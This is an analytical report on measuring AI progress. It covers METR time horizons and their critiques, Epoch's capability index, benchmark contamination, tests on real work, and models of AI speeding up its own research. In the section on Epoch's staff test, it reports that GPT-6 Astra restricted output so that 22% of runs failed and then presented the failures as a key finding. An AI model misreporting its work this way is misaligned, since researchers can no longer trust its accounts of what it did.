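Whether this affects the measured pace depends on the kind of error METR made. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change, because the ratios between horizons would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would make progress look faster than it is. Suppose the times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks. A model that appears to have gone from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, has actually gone from one to eight, which is three. An apparent doubling time of four months would then actually be about 5.3 months.

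METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. This made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler also calculated a hypothetical case in which all the times are wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ from one another. That would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

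The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. One possible bias remains untested because METR has not published the necessary data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would make those tasks seem shorter than they are, and the true trend would be faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

#### The shape of the curve

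METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whether the time goes from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relation between log human time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve that could bend to fit the data but never go down. They also fitted an item-response model, a statistical model from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty based on which systems completed it.

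One analysis found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in line with METR's assumption. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the new curves were better or just more flexible by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the task families, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the omitted results. Both of their models were more accurate than METR-style curves on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and the new curves put some of those systems' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly identical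 for the strongest systems.

The item-response model also gives each AI system an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores, the rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. This supports the trend, since METR's chart seems to track a general ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes are off. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relation between time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than about a day. If there is again a range where difficulty barely rises with task length, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement in ability.

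METR (2026) had already accepted in January that some kind of spline would be better, but had kept the simple formula partly because it was easy to understand. It also conceded that its 80% horizons are not separate measurements, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. When a model gets better at very hard tasks, the whole curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can go down. Other critics think this is a serious problem, and Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. The finding that growth is exponential is less sensitive to these choices. One reply to *How to game the METR plot* was that many other curves also produce exponential growth.

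Moss's main objection concerns forecasts. He fitted four differently shaped trends to the January data, and they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR defends the exponential because it fits models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a particular date. METR sees no evidence of levelling off, but notes that the early part of a curve that later flattens looks just like an exponential. This somewhat supports Moss's objection, since good evidence that horizons have been doubling every few months is compatible with slower growth next year.

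### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Minutes of human work are a convenient unit, but only for tasks on which researchers can time people. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use this unit, so that it can cover a broader range of tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the index can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to anything outside them, but this also makes its numbers harder to interpret.

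Benchmarks are hard to combine because none of them works well for the whole period. Tests that challenged models in 2022 are now too easy, early models would have scored close to zero on today's tests, and developers don't usually run new models on old ones. Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams in different years. Item-response theory solves it by estimating the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the exams together.

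Ho, Denain and colleagues described the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which states how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve again. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The table gives the scores of three imaginary models on two imaginary benchmarks, both with a slope of 1.

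| Model | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Old (C = 1) | 73% | 5% |
| Middle (C = 3) | 95% | 27% |
| New (C = 5) | 99% | 73% |

Now suppose nobody ran the old model on the hard benchmark or the new model on the easy one. Researchers would know only that each scored 73% on a different test. The middle model took both tests, so its scores can be used to compare their difficulty. It scored 95% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, which correspond to log-odds of about 3 and −1, so the hard benchmark is four units harder. The old model's 73% is a log-odds of 1, which puts it two units below the middle model on the easy benchmark. The new model's 73% puts it two units above the middle model on the hard one. The old and new models are therefore four units apart, and the formula predicts that the old model would score 5% on the hard benchmark and the new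 model 99% on the easy one. Epoch's calculation does the same for many models and benchmarks at once, looking for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

The formula does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores the same, and so would stretching the scale and adjusting the slopes to match. Epoch therefore chose both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 when it launched the index in 2025. One point is thus a twentieth of the gap between those two models, which came out about 14 months apart. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds corresponding to a model's expected score by the same factor, and that factor is larger on benchmarks with steeper slopes. Points are not percentages, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more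 capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In late 2025 Epoch estimated that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, one point equals about three and a half weeks of frontier progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for acceleration in several measures and found it in three, but not in WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data. Models taking that test have no external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on other settings. Epoch also notes that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. The three measures that showed acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have made a deliberate effort and a program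 can check the answers, so Epoch warns that the acceleration may be less general than it looks.

METR's and Epoch's estimates both suggest that progress has been faster since about 2024, and their agreement is stronger evidence because their methods are so different. But they measure many of the same models and focus mostly on the same kinds of work, so they can't show that progress has accelerated in, say, negotiating or teaching. Epoch's index also gives each model a single capability score, and two models with the same score can have quite different strengths. If mathematics is over-represented among the benchmarks, a model that improves only at mathematics will rise faster on the index than it should.

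### Percentage scores, saturation and contamination

Most news about AI progress reports a percentage score on a single benchmark, and changes in these scores are a poor guide to the speed of progress. In the imaginary table above, capability rises by the same amount, two units, from the old model to the middle one and from the middle one to the new one. Scores on the easy benchmark rise by 22 percentage points and then 4, which looks like a slowdown, while scores on the hard benchmark rise by 22 points and then 46, which looks like a breakthrough.

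Near the top of the scale, the number of remaining errors is a better measure of progress. A model that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its errors and doubled its odds of success, which is equivalent to going from 50% to 67% in the middle of the scale. This matters a great deal for agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 36% of such tasks, and raising that rate to 99% increases the share to 61%. The length of task that the model completes half the time doubles, from about 34 steps to about 69. Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a tiny gain on a test of short questions can accompany a large gain in time horizon.

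Benchmark scores can hide progress when they are near zero. A model that improves from 0.1% to 1% on a very hard benchmark has increased its odds of success about tenfold, but on a chart it still appears to be stuck at the bottom. Once later models can answer close to half the questions, the score climbs steeply, and a long gradual improvement looks like a sudden leap. Low scores on multiple-choice tests are also harder to interpret because a model that knows nothing can score 25% by guessing among four options.

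Once a benchmark is saturated, it no longer separates the best models. MATH reached that point within about two years, as the top score rose from Minerva's 50% in 2022 to about 95% for OpenAI's o1 in 2024. That leaves only about five percentage points to measure later progress, and some of that gap may be due to mistakes in the benchmark. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 97%, and a model that scores higher has probably been lucky or learned the faulty answers.

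Much pretraining text comes from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the solutions. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions can recall the answers instead of working them out, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination makes models look better than they are. It can also exaggerate the pace of progress if an older model was trained before the benchmark existed and a newer one was trained on many copies of it.

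In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, using GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems. They wrote more than a thousand new problems of similar style and difficulty and kept them private. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems than on the originals. The drop tended to be larger for models that could more easily reproduce the original questions, which suggests that these models had partly memorised them. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, so contamination explained very little of their scores.

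Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against contamination. METR requires this for its private tasks, and when it tests an open model through an outside company, it uses only companies that store none of the data. Developers can still train on tasks that closely resemble the test, which may teach a model a real skill, but a narrower one than the score suggests. Combining benchmarks helps if only a few are contaminated, because one inflated score has a limited effect on an index. If contamination gets worse across most of them at once, the item-response calculation cannot separate it from a rise in capability.

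## Test scores and performance in real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly sharing METR's time-horizon chart on social media, often suggesting that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That suggestion assumes that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary jobs. METR's tasks come with instructions and automatic scoring, whereas people at work often have to figure out what the task is, and a colleague may decide weeks later whether the result was useful. Epoch AI also warned that progress may be slower where no program can check the result.

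### Tasks that people have to judge

In November 2026 METR added some tasks that require judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. One was to design new tests of what an AI system can do, which is METR's own line of work. METR's researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On coding and optimisation tasks, however, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans who attempted them.

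Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. The ratings are also not numerical, so nobody can convert the improvement into a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

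The philosophy task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). METR (2026) had already used it in September to test Opus 5.5 before its release. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses the same dataset, explains the scoring. There are 287 argumentative positions and 763 critiques of them, all by human writers. A human reference rater gave each critique seven marks between 0 and 1, and the model has to predict them. For a reasonably clear critique, the model's error is:

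error = 0.5·|Δ overall quality| + 0.2·|Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1·|Δ clarity| + 0.1·|Δ correctness| + 0.05·|Δ dead weight| + 0.05·|Δ single issue|

Here Δ is the difference between the model's score and the rater's. The formula multiplies centrality by strength because a strong objection to a side issue does little damage. Suppose the rater gives a critique 0.3 overall, 0.8 for centrality and 0.25 for strength. The model gives it 0.6 overall and 0.75 for strength because the prose is fluent, and its other scores match the rater's. The product of centrality and strength is then 0.2 for the rater and 0.6 for the model, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.23.

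The correct answer in this test is one person's opinion. If METR scored its task the same way, the models' shortfall means that other people's marks were closer to the rater's than the models' were. Part of that gap could be a difference in taste, so it is weaker evidence of a mistake than a failed software test.

METR (2026) found a similar contrast when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model was given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise. In September, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its result in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely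 to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but it was unsure.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by the standard they use for each other's work, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

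The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work involving judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the tested models' text output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The code had worked, so an automatic check might well have passed the experiment. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but put so much into a chart that nothing in it came across effectively, while a human designer produced a clean and simple one.

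*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's own capability index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This preference may be the most serious failing, because a model that cannot tell good work from bad gains little from checking its own.

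A model with an average score of 82% will still complete few jobs. If a job has ten criteria and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. With a 95% chance on each, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. Models could therefore improve for years without taking over a job and then take it over fairly suddenly. In one small example at Epoch, Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch now partly automates that step and has removed it from the test. As a result, the headline result understates what AI can do, because the test no longer includes the task that models had learned.

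The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. These figures date from the generation of GPT-5, released in August 2025, so they are useful mainly as a baseline. Agents failed nearly all of these paid projects when METR already put the time horizon at more than two hours.

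### What OpenAI and Google see inside the company

Epoch is small and its work is unusual, whereas OpenAI and Google can observe their models on a much larger scale because their staff delegate tasks to them every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examined such use among the company's researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the central finding, that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best public models have even odds of completing work that would take a person 27 hours, roughly nine times as long.

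In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the two companies' data to criticize forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time inside each company with the length that such forecasts imply. For his main comparison, he converts the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an expected METR horizon and divides that by the company's internal horizon. He makes the same comparison with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years, and with an estimate for the best model available on 1 September.

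| Predicted horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model's index score | 33 | 41 |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the best index score on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and by 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of three-hour tasks, which is consistent with a 12-minute horizon at 80% reliability if the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. A logistic curve of METR's type through both OpenAI figures reaches 50% at a little over two hours. At 50%, the gap between OpenAI's internal tasks and METR's best result is about thirteenfold, compared with 133-fold at 80%. The 80% horizon is also the weaker of METR's two measurements.

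Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal starting measure. Scores do differ by subject. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on the general index, 170 on a mathematics version and 164 on a software version. But the frontier gains a point roughly every three and a half weeks, so using the software score would set the prediction back by only about seven weeks. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that reduces the predicted horizon by a factor of about 1.4, which hardly affects a 33-fold gap. A different mix of benchmarks won't close the gap if they all consist of tidy, checkable tasks.

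Anthropic may also be far ahead. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR could not publish most of what it considered the best evidence from its inside access. In Epoch's staff test, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points, which gives this possibility some support. But Fable 5.2 still failed to meet the employee standard on every task, so a lead for Anthropic would probably explain only part of the gap.

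The objection about impossible tasks is more damaging, at least to the 80% figures. A researcher may ask an agent for something that no one could do with the files and permissions available. The imaginary model from the explanation of METR's method has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 11 minutes. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop to about 2 minutes, while its 50% horizon would drop only to 41 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon at all. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for a large part of a 33-fold gap without the model being any less able. An employer might reasonably count these cases as failures anyway, because a good human assistant would notice the problem and ask for what was missing.

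Naam's ratios, if right, measure how far performance in real work lags behind the benchmarks, not how fast it is improving. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, real work would stay about 18 months behind. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October.

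Four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed during it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If researchers hand over harder three-hour tasks as agents improve, the success rate on three-hour tasks will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The task lengths are also rough, and must largely be estimates, because no person does a task that an agent has completed.

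In the same September instalment, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because a system that can do some tasks that would take a person several days may still fail at many that would take an afternoon. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.

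### Trials with programmers

AI can be useful long before it can complete a whole task without help. In early 2025, METR ran a trial to test whether AI makes people faster. It gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20% faster.

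Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. Being able to do tasks that take a newcomer an hour evidently didn't make it helpful to people who had known their code for years. The trial also showed that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is speeding them up, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's report that many of its staff feel AI is accelerating their research.

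METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up in which newer models materially sped programmers up instead of slowing them down. METR doesn't trust the exact size of the effect, because too many participants no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time. *cyborg evals*, a LessWrong post, quotes a METR survey in which 30% to 50% of developers said they were making such choices.

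Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 2.5 hours out of ten, or 25%. If the programmer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the measured saving is one hour out of seven, or 14%. So the true effect was probably larger than METR's raw data suggested.

Many programmers also run several agents at once, which makes the time for each task misleading. Someone who works on three one-hour tasks at the same time and finishes them all in 90 minutes has taken longer on each task but half as long overall. METR is changing the study design and exploring other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

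Dependence on AI also makes it harder to measure time horizons. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who rely on AI have become slower without it, and gives the example of a task that took a person 8 hours in 2024 and would take 20 hours today. If METR timed such people on its new long tasks, those tasks would look two and a half times as long as they would have in 2024. Models that completed them would get longer horizons without being any more capable.

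### Economic effects

Models overtake people on one benchmark after another, but Hong and colleagues observe that AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly. They attribute this partly to the benchmarks, which often compare new models with older ones rather than with people. They say developers also sometimes train their models for these benchmarks. Their own test suggests a further reason, since a person must still find and fix each mistake in work that meets 65% of the requirements.

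Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that the effect might stay modest even where AI does most of the visible work. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies. Contrary to what many people expected, engineers have not become obsolete, and software output has not exploded with everyone building their own programs instead of buying them. He observes that these companies release software somewhat faster, but that it isn't clear whether their users are better off. People can give AI any task they can specify, which leaves them with the work between those tasks, such as deciding what to build. That work is harder to specify and becomes the bottleneck. If Hong and colleagues are right that reliability is the main obstacle, the economic effect could grow quickly once models become reliable enough, but Narayanan expects no sudden change even when AI can do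 every task people can specify.

### Which pace each measure supports

The measures disagree partly because they track different things.

| What is changing | Evidence | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Ability on checkable tasks | METR's time horizons | Doubling about every 3.6 months |
| Ability on tasks needing judgement | METR's evaluation designs | From "clearly below" to "borderline above the bar" in a year |
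| Reliability on delegated work | OpenAI's internal data | Slower growth than forecasts from June to October, by Naam's estimate |
| Speed of people working with AI | METR's trials of programmers | From a 19% slowdown to a speed-up of uncertain size |

METR's doubling time is well supported for checkable software tasks, but the evidence does not support applying it to a whole profession. The evidence shows improvement in judgement and delegated work but does not establish a reliable rate. Repeated results from OpenAI's researchers or Epoch's staff, on tasks of constant difficulty, would show whether performance in real work is staying a year or two behind the benchmarks or falling further behind.

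## What drives the pace, and whether AI is speeding up its own development

Whether the recent pace will last depends on what drives it. Developers have used more computation for training and used it more efficiently, and they have let models work longer on each answer and use software. Some of these inputs can keep growing for years, while others have produced one-time gains. AI now does much of the work of AI research, so it may have become an important input too.

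### Chips and money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers run more chips at once, run them for longer and buy better ones. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives growth of about 5.2-fold a year, mostly from higher spending and partly from better chips.

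If a training run costs $1 billion today, 3.5-fold annual growth would bring the cost to about $150 billion in four years. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that investors still supply most of the money, expecting later profits. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 when he wrote. This creates a separate feedback loop, because revenue pays for more chips, which can bring in more revenue. But if investors lost confidence or sales flattened, spending on training could slow within a year or two.

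The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computation used in training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest developers have made up the difference by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half. If a company with an eighth of the total increased its computation fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year and reach 100% after three years. It could postpone this limit by using more of its computation for the final training run, which took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, but it would then have less for experiments.

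Electricity is another constraint. The largest data centres need nearly a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Epoch AI still expects the trends in computation and cost to continue through 2030.

### Algorithms and data

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If a new method needs a third as much, a developer who uses the same amount as before can get a result that used to take three times as much. Researchers therefore multiply training computation by the efficiency gain and call the product "effective compute".

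In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If computation also grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gain makes effective compute grow fiftyfold a year. The efficiency estimate is so uncertain because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, so researchers have few models to compare. In one comparison, gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge after about the same amount of training computation. This implies an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

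Much of the improvement may come from data instead of algorithms. Developers now filter web text heavily, pay specialists for examples and train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. Researchers used distillation to keep 97% of the performance of BERT, an early language model, with 3% of its training computation.

Some methods also save more computation as models get bigger. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the computation. Steady gains in efficiency may therefore come partly from a few old ideas that help more with each larger training run, not only from new ideas. If so, slower growth in computation would slow the gains in efficiency too.

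The supply of training text may also run short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own checked attempts instead, but in biology checking an attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

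### Reinforcement learning, longer answers and agents

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, the early reasoning models did as well as non-reasoning models trained with about ten times as much computation.

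Part of this boost may be temporary. Suppose a developer increases its training computation fivefold each year, and in one year raises the share used for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%. The computation for reinforcement learning then grows 250-fold that year. The next year it can grow tenfold at most, even if the developer uses all its training computation for reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* bases its forecast of slower growth on this argument. The forecast gives the slowdown until 2027 to appear, so its absence so far doesn't refute the forecast.

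The computation that models use to answer questions can also rise quickly for a while. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth can't continue for long because a share can't exceed 100%, and computation used to run models isn't available for training them.

Agent software costs little by comparison, because developers can improve it without retraining the model. According to one 2023 estimate, individual techniques applied after pretraining, including scaffolding, usually improved performance by about as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation would. Agent software also lets models run experiments and edit code, so they can take part in the research that improves them. This indirect effect may turn out to be larger than the direct one.

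### A model of the research feedback loop

AI research produces better AI, which can then do more research. Whether this makes progress faster and faster depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Developers have already made some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicate pages from the training text.

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and E for all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The simplest model is:

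A = E^r

The exponent r is the return to research. Doubling the total effort doubles efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it. If r is above 1, the work less than doubles, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes more time, and if r is exactly 1, they all take the same time.

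In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases. In one case, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before (r is about 1.7), and in the other it takes three times as much (r is about 0.6).

| Doubling | AI workforce | Months if work rises 1.5-fold | Months if work rises threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3rd | 4 | 6.8 | 27 |
| 4th | 8 | 5.1 | 40.5 |

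In the accelerating case, the intervals shrink so fast that their total never exceeds 48 months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. Efficiency can't actually become infinite, so some other limit would have to apply first. It is unclear how far efficiency would rise before then.

Chan and colleagues cite a study by Ho and Whitfill that used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates of r are very uncertain, and many plausible values lie below 1.

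#### Before full automation

People still do part of the research, so doubling efficiency does not yet double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the feedback loop into three links: how much research improves algorithms, how much those improvements raise capability, and how much the added capability increases research effort. They multiply the strengths of the links, and if the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more staff or chips.

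The economists assume that r is 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they infer that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capability index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would also have to double research productivity, which means raising it by about 15% per point. They roughly estimate that the increase since coding agents came out has been 9% per point. Over 4.5 points, that raises productivity by about half, so AI is speeding up research, but not yet enough for the loop to sustain itself. They add that the effect has been getting stronger.

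This result depends heavily on the inputs. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which the estimated 9% would already exceed. But OpenAI's 100-fold rise in computation for internal coding suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold, which would lower r again. The calculation is more useful for showing which figures matter than for determining whether the industry has crossed the threshold.

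#### Bottlenecks

Any task that only people can do limits the whole loop. If people must do 10% of the work and AI does the other 90% a hundred times as fast, research as a whole goes about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this a condition for acceleration:

λ · min(η, μ / (1 − σ)) > β

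Here η measures how fast the computation available for research grows as AI improves, and μ measures how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. σ is higher when other work can more easily substitute for those tasks. The smaller of the two terms in brackets sets the limit, so adding many AI workers achieves little if the share of human-only tasks hardly falls. A low λ means that researchers often duplicate one another's work, and a high β means that ideas quickly get harder to find.

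Experiments may be a bottleneck too, because researchers need chips to find out whether an idea works. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and two versions of its model gave opposite results. AI labour can largely make up for a shortage of chips if small experiments are informative enough, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, in which case an intelligence explosion driven by software alone looks impossible. Time is also a constraint, since a training run can take three months or more.

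### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of the evidence on whether AI has begun to noticeably speed up its own development is held inside AI companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest look outsiders have had at it.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its study of Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

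The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which includes unreleased models. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

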